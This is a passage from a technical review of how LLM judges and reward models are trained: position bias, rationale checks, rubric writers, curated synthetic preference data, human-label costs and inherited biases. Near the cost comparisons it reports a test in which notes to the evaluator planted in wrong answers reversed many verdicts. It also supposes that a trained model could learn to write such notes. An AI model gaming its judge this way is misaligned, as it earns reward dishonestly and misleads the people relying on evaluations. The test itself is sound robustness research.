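Whitehouse and colleagues tried several ways to reduce position bias. They trained the main J1 models on every pair in both orders and rewarded each correct verdict. In a separate experiment with the small model, they gave the reward only if the verdicts in both orders were correct.

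They also trained a pointwise judge, although their data contained no scores for single answers. The judge scored each answer in a pair from 0 to 10 without seeing the other. Both judgments earned a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. The label doesn't specify what score each answer deserves, so the reward depends only on the order of the scores.

The table gives position-consistent accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter models. For pointwise judges, a tie counts as an error.

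| Judge | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| J1, pairs in one random order | 38.3 | 36.6 |
| J1, pairs in both orders | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| J1, reward only if right in both orders | 43.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama, pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 46.3 |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8 | 57.7 |

The stricter reward helped, but it lowered ordinary accuracy on PPE correctness by 0.8 points, and the judge still changed its verdict on 28.7% of the PPE pairs when the answers swapped places. Scoring answers separately (pointwise) was more effective. On JudgeBench, the untrained Llama model with pointwise scoring slightly outscored the best pairwise J1 of the same size.

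The advantage of pointwise judging was smaller at 70 billion parameters, where the pointwise and pairwise versions of J1 both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench. Ties between scores also lower a pointwise judge's agreement with human preferences. The large pointwise judge matched only 50.6% of PPE's human votes, against 66.3% for the pairwise judge. Averaging 32 scores per answer, which makes ties rarer, raised the pointwise judge's agreement to 65.1% but required 32 times as many judgments.

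Whitehouse and colleagues later added a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on both formats together. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *J1 Poster ICLR2026* that combined training beat training on either format alone.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem is good evidence of sound reasoning, because few wrong arguments lead to the right number. A correct verdict between two answers is much weaker evidence, because a guess is right half the time. If a judge finds the decisive flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and a quarter of its rewarded judgments are lucky guesses.

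Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with those that human annotators had written for HelpSteer3-Preference. Even when a judge's verdict was correct, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained with rewards based on its verdicts. In an illustrative example, a judge calls two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and prefers one for its structure. The human annotator preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

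These figures depend on how well a model can compare critiques. The researchers checked their method on only 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5 mini classified 86% of them correctly when it compared their main points with a human critique, but only 49% when it assessed them without one. A judge may also have a good reason that the annotator did not mention.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how well a judge's reasons match people's, and reports that the match declined during verdict-only training. A reward that also counted the reasons raised the match from 25% to 37%.

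### Human critiques as supervision

Wang and colleagues built human critiques into the reward. The judge received 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus for right verdicts if its main points overlapped enough with the annotator's. Accuracy fell on most of their tests when they also gave the bonus to good critiques with wrong verdicts.

Most preference datasets have no critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the bonus. They kept updating it during training, because a version trained only on early critiques became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, and rewarding just the verdict elsewhere, worked worse than ignoring critiques altogether. The researchers attribute this to conflicting rewards, since the same quality of judgment could receive a higher reward on one dataset than on another.

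The bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven test sets, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. On RewardBench 2, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.6%. The difference was larger when the judge selected answers for another model. Without selection, that model solved 77.1% of the coding problems in HumanEval+. Choosing the best of eight attempts with the verdict-only judge lowered the figure to 75.0%, while choosing with the judge trained on critiques raised it to 86.0%.

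Wang and colleagues also used each judge as the reward model for training a chatbot. Four language models compared the two chatbots' answers, preferring those from the chatbot trained with the critique-based judge 52% of the time and those from the other 39% of the time. The preferred chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the models were not simply favouring longer answers. These results suggest that better reasons can make a judge more useful than a small gain in benchmark accuracy implies. But the method again requires human data, of a kind even more expensive than preference labels.

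### Decision certificates

DeCert, the method in *Judging the Justification*, treats a rationale as a certificate for the verdict and needs no human critiques. Models rate soundness, coverage and support, each by a specific procedure.

To assess soundness, a model splits the rationale into separate claims and checks each against the evidence and the claims it depends on, since a conclusion is only as reliable as its weakest premise. To assess coverage, another model lists up to six issues that matter to the comparison, without seeing the judge's rationale. The coverage rating depends on how many of these issues the rationale addresses, weighted by importance.

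For support, DeCert assumes that every criterion the rationale ignores might favour the other answer. When the criteria that it does address all clearly favour the chosen answer, the calculation is:

support = (1 + weight of criteria addressed − weight of criteria ignored) / 2

For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. A rationale that establishes an advantage in correctness and following instructions has a support rating of (1 + 0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = 0.65. One that establishes an advantage only in clarity has a rating of 0.15, even if all its claims are true.

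Accuracy was a few points higher than with verdict-only training, but the rationales changed more. The share containing a conclusion that did not follow from its premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. After training, the judge built on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment of that fact in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%.

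Position bias also fell, although the researchers did not train on swapped answers. On HelpSteer3's test pairs, the Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy rose from 45.2% to 60.0%. A judge that has to cite specific evidence may be less likely to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

DeCert gives the models that rate rationales narrower tasks than GPT-5 mini had when it assessed critiques without a human reference, but their errors can still pass to the judge. Agreement with human checklists of reasons rose only from 0.21 to 0.26, out of a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues also caution that a better rationale may not reflect how the judge reached its verdict.

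### Solving a problem and judging answers to it

Models sometimes misjudge answers even to questions they can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked models to solve questions and then, separately, to judge pairs of answers to the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct misjudged 37.3% of the pairs for questions it had solved, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In one question, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point on y = f(x). Substitution gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The model solved the problem correctly when asked to, but as a judge it approved an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and rejected the correct one.

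S2J has the judge solve the problem before comparing the answers. The judge gets a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. If a prompt has no answer key, a separate reward model scores the judge's own answer, and the judge gets the 0.5 for solving the problem if that score is closer to the better answer's score than to the worse answer's. For these prompts, the judge can get that 0.5 only on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

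| Reward | Solved questions misjudged | PPE correctness | PPE human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.3% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
| Solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Solution and verdict | 21.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Rewarding the judge only for its solutions made it a worse judge, so it also had to learn to use its solution when comparing the answers. Part of the remaining gap may reflect solutions that were correct by luck. The gap was largest, at 32.5%, on GPQA, whose difficult multiple-choice science questions a model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. On MATH, the gap fell from 33.7% to 12.1%.

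Training only on mathematics lowered agreement with human preferences to 54.7%. The final judge's 64.3% agreement depended on adding human-labelled preference pairs from HelpSteer3.

### Training a rubric writer with the judge

In EvalPlanner and S2J, the judge itself writes the plans and solutions. Several methods from 2026 instead train two models, one to write a rubric for each prompt and another to apply it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training the two and rewards each for leading to the right verdict. Freezing one while the other learns makes it clearer which of them caused an improvement.

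*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to pointwise scores. The rubric writer sees only the prompt and lists criteria. The judge then decides whether a single answer meets each one, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. With five equally weighted criteria, only six scores are possible, so ties are common. Rubric-ARROW therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false".

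During training, the judge scores each answer several times. A score for the better answer earns a reward if it is above the worse answer's average score, and a score for the worse answer earns one if it is below the better answer's average. Comparing with an average reduces the effect of random variation. If the true gap between two answers equals the standard deviation of the scores, the paper's formula implies that the comparison gives the right order 76% of the time with one score per answer and 82% with five.

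While the rubric writer trains, the judge is frozen, and a rubric earns a reward if it leads the judge to score the better answer higher. A penalty discourages long or repetitive rubrics. In one test case, a question about birding and bird watching, another method's rubric gave credit for concision and a neutral tone, and an inaccurate answer won. Rubric-ARROW's criteria focused on answering the question accurately, and the other answer won.

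Jiang and colleagues started both models from Qwen3-8B, which averaged 57.3 over ten test results when prompted to write and apply rubrics. Fine-tuning on existing rubrics and on verdicts from GPT-5 mini raised the average to 69.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 73.1. About three-quarters of the gain came from copying a stronger model. Reinforcement learning still helped when the judge's preferences were used to train a chatbot, which scored 80.7 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 78.0 with the judge that had only been fine-tuned.

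A rubric writer rewarded for telling two answers apart can still produce a poor rubric. If the better answers in the training pairs usually cite sources, for example, a criterion that requires sources will earn rewards even on prompts that don't call for any. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which trains a rubric writer against a fixed judge, treats telling two given answers apart and staying faithful to the task as separate goals and measures both.

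## What more data buys and how much human labelling is still needed

Synthetic preference pairs cost so little that a developer can collect millions, but adding unchecked pairs has rarely produced a better reward model. Most of the gains have come from selecting and relabelling pairs, and the largest project of this kind still relied on people to guide the labelling models.

### Selecting 80,000 pairs

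In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cut a set of about 378,000 public preference pairs to about 80,000. About 93% of the original pairs came from Magpie, a collection in which Llama models wrote both the prompts and the answers. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, had scored five answers to each Magpie prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from larger ones, so the researchers first lowered the scores of the weaker models' Magpie pairs by hand. They then ranked the Magpie pairs by the average score of their two answers and kept the top 30% in mathematics and in coding, and the top 10% of the rest. In the final dataset, ArmoRM had labelled 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 10% and people 17%.

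The table gives RewardBench scores for two sizes of reward model. The 700,000 pairs are a separate mixture that other researchers assembled from eight datasets.

| Training data | 8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 pairs, other sources | 86.9 | 88.1 |
| 378,000 pairs, unselected | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| 80,000 pairs, selected | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Selection added only 0.7 and 1.2 points. The larger gap, between the first two rows, reflects a different choice of datasets. Nearly all of that gap comes from Chat Hard, where the 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.7 when trained on the 700,000 pairs and 87.5 when trained on the 378,000. The smaller collection included the OffsetBias pairs, many of which resemble Chat Hard's test items, and some of the collection's prompts overlapped with the benchmark's.

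Later scores from the same team, in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), suggest that the advantage was mostly limited to RewardBench and its successor. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pairs scored 92.5 and 73.1 on those two benchmarks, against 85.6 and 64.0 for a reward model trained on the 700,000 pairs. On five other benchmarks, the first model averaged 65.1 and the second 66.2. The comparison is rough because the training settings differed. In 2024, the team had reported that further selection raised the larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8, but wrote that they could not tell whether such scores reflected overfitting.

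### Curating 40 million pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, the team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or answers in over 99% of them. The first stage of curation covered fewer than a million pairs and repeated four steps eight times:

1. People label a small group of pairs, the gold set.
2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, the silver set, and test it on the gold set.
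3. A search finds new pairs that resemble the gold pairs on which the reward model did badly.
4. Language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

Language models also described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and controversial the comparison was, and what a good answer would need. The search used these descriptions along with the conversation. The number of new pairs it retrieved depended on p, the probability that the reward model gave to the human choice:

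new pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

The researchers therefore added eight new pairs for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong. They added four for a gold pair that it got right with a probability of 0.6, and one for a gold pair that it got right with a probability of 0.95. To label the new pairs, they combined repeated verdicts from each of several language models.

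In the second stage, two reward models checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. One was the best model from the first stage, and the other was trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best first-stage model disagreed with a pair's original label, language models judged the pair again with gold examples in the prompt. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its original label matched the judgment of the model trained on human-verified pairs and that of either the best first-stage model or the language models.

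This filtering left 26 million pairs. People who judged a sample of them agreed with the label 86% of the time, compared with 71% when the team's two reward models from 2024 did the filtering. Even with the better filter, people rejected about one label in seven, though some of those disagreements may be differences of taste.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 88.6. The new 8-billion-parameter model was also better for training a chatbot than the team's older 27-billion-parameter reward model, with the resulting chatbots averaging 52.3 and 49.0 respectively on four chat benchmarks. The base model still mattered, since Qwen3-8B trained on the same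 pairs averaged only 79.3.

### More pairs with and without curation

Liu and colleagues trained reward models on an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of quality. The table shows average benchmark scores at the start and after the eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
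| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered by models alone, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, the researchers added 12 million more pairs without curation, and the resulting model did not beat the seed model. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain this with so many pairs, so the original labels probably contain systematic errors, or most of the pairs add nothing new. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the 70-billion-parameter model.

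Combining datasets did not help either. A reward model trained on all the popular public preference datasets averaged 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 averaged by a model trained on only the best one.

### Correctness improves with scale more reliably than taste

Extra data also helps some kinds of judgment more than others. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The labels came from human users' votes, with the answer that had more net votes counted as the better one. The paper tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on three groups of tests.

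The first group of tests was adversarial, with wrong answers that contained a planted error or missed the point of the question. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more data at every model size. The second group tested objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics, science and code. The smallest model did not improve on any of these six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.

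The third group, which was subjective, consisted of Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's annotations and verdicts from GPT-4. On this group, loss soon levelled off or rose, whatever the model's size.

Wang and colleagues offer style as a partial explanation. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the StackExchange pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the latter pairs rose with more data as it came to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that relies less on style can agree with them less often.

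Style cannot fully explain these results, though. Loss on HelpSteer2 also did not fall with more data, and correcting for style made little difference there. Even after the correction, more training data did not clearly improve performance on the subjective tests, and the researchers have not determined why.

This finding about StackExchange votes does not hold for all preference data. On PPE's human votes, which also come from Chatbot Arena, the best earlier open model scored 64.2%, while the Skywork model scored 77.3% with 26 million curated pairs and 79.8% with the reversed pairs added. Training data from the same website could account for part of this gain. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model only on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, it scored 69.4%, higher than with any other single public dataset they tried. More data can evidently improve agreement with people's tastes if the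 labels reflect those tastes.

It also helps to train on a large, rough dataset before a smaller, cleaner one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs, with and without earlier training on the StackExchange votes. The earlier training raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% on PPE's mathematics pairs, and from 64.8% to 66.7% on PPE's human votes. When the fine-tuning set had 800,000 pairs, the gains shrank to 3.7 and 0.8 points.

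### What the human labels contributed

The Skywork team lacked the resources to repeat its whole pipeline without people, so it tested the parts in a single round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples added another 0.9 points.

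The "human" labels here came from annotators who could consult search engines and leading language models. They had to search when checking factual claims and instruct a language model to run code, but they made the final decision. In a separate experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with varying help.

| Training data added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 71.0 |
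| Labels from people who saw only the conversation and answers | 71.4 |
| Labels from people who also saw the models' descriptions | 72.1 |
| Labels from people with the descriptions, tools and full protocol | 74.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the tools and the protocol. Unaided labels added 0.4 points, which is less than the difference of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between the three sets before the experiment. The result supports having people check carefully with good tools, but it is little evidence that quick human opinions help.

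Liu and colleagues also checked how often several labelling methods matched the gold labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% of them, people without language models matched 81%, and models guided by people and by retrieved examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. Annotators produced the gold labels under the team's own protocol, with help from language models, so these percentages measure how closely each method reproduces that protocol's results rather than how accurate it is.

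The researchers report that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results. They say they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models at this scale, so stronger labellers might narrow the gap. They also tested only reward models that output a score, and a judge that writes rationales might need a different amount of human data.

### How large the human share must be

Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of Skywork's 26 million pairs, or at most 1.9%. The true share may be much smaller, because fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which would come to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, that many labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

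Andrei (2024) recommends a far higher proportion in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge with Synthetic Data*, a blog post for Atla, a company that sells AI evaluators. The post advises that people label at least 60% of the preference data, but it cites no experiment for the figure. For 26 million pairs, that would mean at least 15.6 million human labels, which would cost about $12.5 million at HREF's rate of $0.80 per label.

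Few studies have directly tested different ratios of synthetic to human-labelled data. Wang and colleagues, who built the Self-Taught Evaluator, trained a judge for one round on each of several mixtures of their synthetic pairs and human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2.

| Human-labelled share | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 |
| 17% | 85.8 |
| 33% | 83.3 |
| 50% | 84.2 |
| 67% | 85.8 |
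| 83% | 84.7 |
| 100% | 85.6 |

Two mixtures with very different shares of human data tie for the best score, and the worst-scoring mixture lies between them, so much of the variation may be chance. Wang and colleagues also tried training a judge on human labels first and then using it to write judgments for the synthetic pairs, but this did not clearly beat synthetic data alone.

The newer *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human-labelled and synthetic data at equal cost. The researchers trained models to answer questions, not to judge answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, against one or two cents for a synthetic pair. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic answers and a 32-billion-parameter model labelled them. The researchers measured how often another language model preferred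 a trained model's answers to reference answers.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Human labels from HelpSteer3 overtook synthetic data on general helpfulness in two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000, and they never matched it on summaries. The gains may have levelled off early because the generator was small, since more samples from one weak model add little new information.

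Banerjee and colleagues also split the $13,000 between human labels and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human labels. For helpfulness, this meant that humans labelled about 13% to 43% of the pairs. On average, the mixtures did not beat the better of the two pure datasets. In one case, a Llama model trained on mixed data won 52% to 56% of comparisons on summaries, compared with 59% when trained on human data alone and 72% on synthetic data alone.

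Human labels also varied widely in value. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit scores did worse on helpfulness than their untrained versions. WorldPM likewise found that Reddit votes were worse training data than StackExchange votes. A rule that sets only the percentage of human labels doesn't account for these differences.

Recent work often applies human effort to only part of the data. *EnGRICH* (2026), for example, trains a judge on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which also include guidance derived from human critiques. Skywork's pipeline got more use out of each human label by using it to test the reward model, guide the search for new pairs and give the language models an example to follow.

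Liu and colleagues suggest planning a dataset by the price of each kind of label:

total cost ≈ $0.50 × gold pairs + $0.05 × silver pairs + $0.01 × automatically filtered pairs

At illustrative prices, a developer with $50,000 could buy 50,000 gold pairs, 200,000 silver pairs and 1.5 million filtered pairs. Human labelling would take half the budget but supply only about 3% of the data.

### Trained judges against prompted frontier models

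A developer can also skip the training and prompt a leading general model to judge. Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of all the language models they used for labelling. This ensemble averaged 86.0 on their seven benchmarks, against 88.6 for their best trained reward model. The ensemble judged correctness better, scoring 87.8 on JudgeBench against the trained model's 83.4, but the trained model agreed more often with PPE's human votes (79.8% against 75.7%).

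Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models, judges that return a probability for each possible verdict without writing text. The table compares three of the strongest with prompted general models. The RewardBench 2 scores come from a sample of 300 cases.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 84.6 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
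| DReX-Max | 83.7 | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |

The best decision models match GPT-5.6 when it does not reason. With reasoning, the general models lead the best decision model by about 8 to 10 points on JudgeBench, but by much less on the other two tests. These comparisons are of finished products, so they do not show how much synthetic training data contributed to any model's performance.

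Reasoning seems to matter more than size or special training for hard questions of correctness. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, scored 65.6% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% with it. Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, scored 66.6%. However, Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with reasoning, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev.

A reference answer can close most of the gap. When GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer for each prompt, Jev's JudgeBench score rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. This is especially economical for best-of-16 selection, where one reference serves all 16 answers. With these references, Jev picked a correct answer for 90.8% of prompts at $0.0051 per prompt, compared with 91.2% at $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 94.6% at $0.1308 for Opus.

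*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of Jev with GPT-6 Astra, set to a low level of reasoning. GPT-6 cost $12.18 per 1,000 judgments, 277 times as much as Jev at $0.044. Jev was only 1.7 points less accurate over 4,850 judgments, but it trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer.

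Jev's stated confidence helped identify these harder cases. Li and colleagues accepted its confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 test pairs, this combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of correctness questions, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

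Cheap judges can also be easier to manipulate. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The note reversed 23% of the correct verdicts by Jev and 49% of those by Mercury-Decide, another decision model, but none of those by DReX-Max. A model trained with such a judge as its reward model could learn to write these notes.

The main alternative to a trained judge may be a cheap general model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that several inexpensive prompted models matched human pass-or-fail decisions on proofs about as well as frontier models did, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. The frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality. Their correlations with human scores were 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the inexpensive models.

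Whether training a judge saves money therefore depends on the number of judgments and the price of the alternative. Suppose a developer spends $50,000 on training data and the finished judge costs as little to run as Jev. Ignoring the cost of compute for training, the developer would recover the money after about 4.1 million judgments if the alternative were GPT-6, which is enough to select the best of 16 answers to some 260,000 prompts. If the alternative were GPT-4.1 mini, which cost $0.39 per 1,000 judgments in Li and colleagues' test, the developer would need about 145 million judgments.

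## Biases a judge takes over from its teacher and its base model

A judge can take over a bias from the teacher that labels its training pairs, from regularities in the generated answers, or from its base model. A teacher that favours long answers will label them as better. If the good answers in the data contain more lists than the bad ones, the judge can learn to reward lists even when every label is right. The base model already has preferences before judge training begins. The right repair depends on the source of the bias, since a better teacher cannot remove a preference that came with the base model, and a judge built on a new base model will still learn a pattern that remains in the data.

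Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call the general problem bias inheritance. They fine-tuned language models on mixtures of real and synthetic data and found that inherited biases harmed performance on tasks directly related to the bias. They tried three remedies, and the success of each depended on the task and the bias.

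### Why random errors average out and shared biases do not

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of answers in which length is unrelated to quality, so the longer answer is better in exactly half. Two teachers label the pairs, and each gets 20% wrong. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other makes them only by choosing a longer answer that is worse.

| | Random errors | Bias towards length |
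|---|---|---|
| Correct labels where the longer answer is better | 4,000 of 5,000 | 5,000 of 5,000 |
| Correct labels where the shorter answer is better | 4,000 of 5,000 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 5,000 (50%) | 7,000 (70%) |

The random teacher's labels are unrelated to length, so it prefers the longer answer about 50% of the time. Chance would typically move that figure by about 4 points in a sample of 100 pairs, but by only 0.4 points in 10,000 pairs. The biased teacher's figure stays near 70% however large the dataset grows. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was length would learn to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and more data would only make that estimate more precise.

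Random errors still shrink the reward gap that a model learns between better and worse answers. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a reward model that always identified the better answer would learn a gap of only ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, though it would still rank the answers correctly. A real judge trained on the biased teacher's labels would also have some evidence of quality, so its preference for length would do the most harm where quality is hard to assess.

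The direction of a trained judge's mistakes helps to separate bias from noise. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark JudgeBiasBench from human-labelled pairs of answers. It covers 12 biases, including preferences for length, citations, confident wording and attractive formatting. For most of these biases, a language model rewrote both answers, adding the preferred feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The researchers then counted how many verdicts changed.

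Random variation alone would change about as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For GPT-3.5, 1,087 went from right to wrong and 118 the other way. For a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Patterns in the generated answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies five features of generated answers that a judge can mistake for quality: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

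The researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by turning a plain statement about blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change an answer in other ways, so the model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewritten versions instead of using the original. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

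The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a version of the roughly 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team selected in 2024. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and 40.6% for flattery. It was only 12.6% for structure, because people liked lists about as much as the models did.

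Some of this conflict is probably ordinary disagreement, since people often split over such pairs. The correlations are better evidence of bias. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked.

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares correspond to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18 for a model with no other information. The imbalance for jargon is small, yet the reward models strongly preferred jargon, which suggests that training can amplify a weak pattern.

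The study treats the training labels as human preferences, but another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied about three-quarters of the labels in the Skywork selection. Part of the imbalance may therefore reflect ArmoRM's preferences rather than people's. If so, the bias came from a teacher model as well as from the answers.

The training data cannot be the whole explanation either. Bharadwaj and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the controlled pairs. These general models also favoured vague answers more than people did, and chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. All four reward models learned from the same training pairs, so the researchers could not compare them with reward models trained on more balanced data.

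### Values that come with the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the preferences that reward models keep from their base models. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama by the same developer, with the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom".

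The researchers measured the difference with word lists from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success, ability and freedom, while "communion" words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship. Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiar words.

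The difference was moderate, as even Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. Gemma-based ones averaged five communion words and no agency words. On a second word list, for positive questions, Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

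The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities that the base models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two base models over the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues used a result from the theory of RLHF. Under mild conditions, one model can count as a version of another that was tuned with some reward, and that reward depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. They weighted the ratio by the average probability, so that tokens neither model would produce have little effect:

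score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gave a word a probability of 0.6 and Llama gave it 0.2, the score would be 0.4 × (−1.10) = −0.44. A junk token with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a far larger ratio, but its score would be about −0.000003.

For small versions of the two models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

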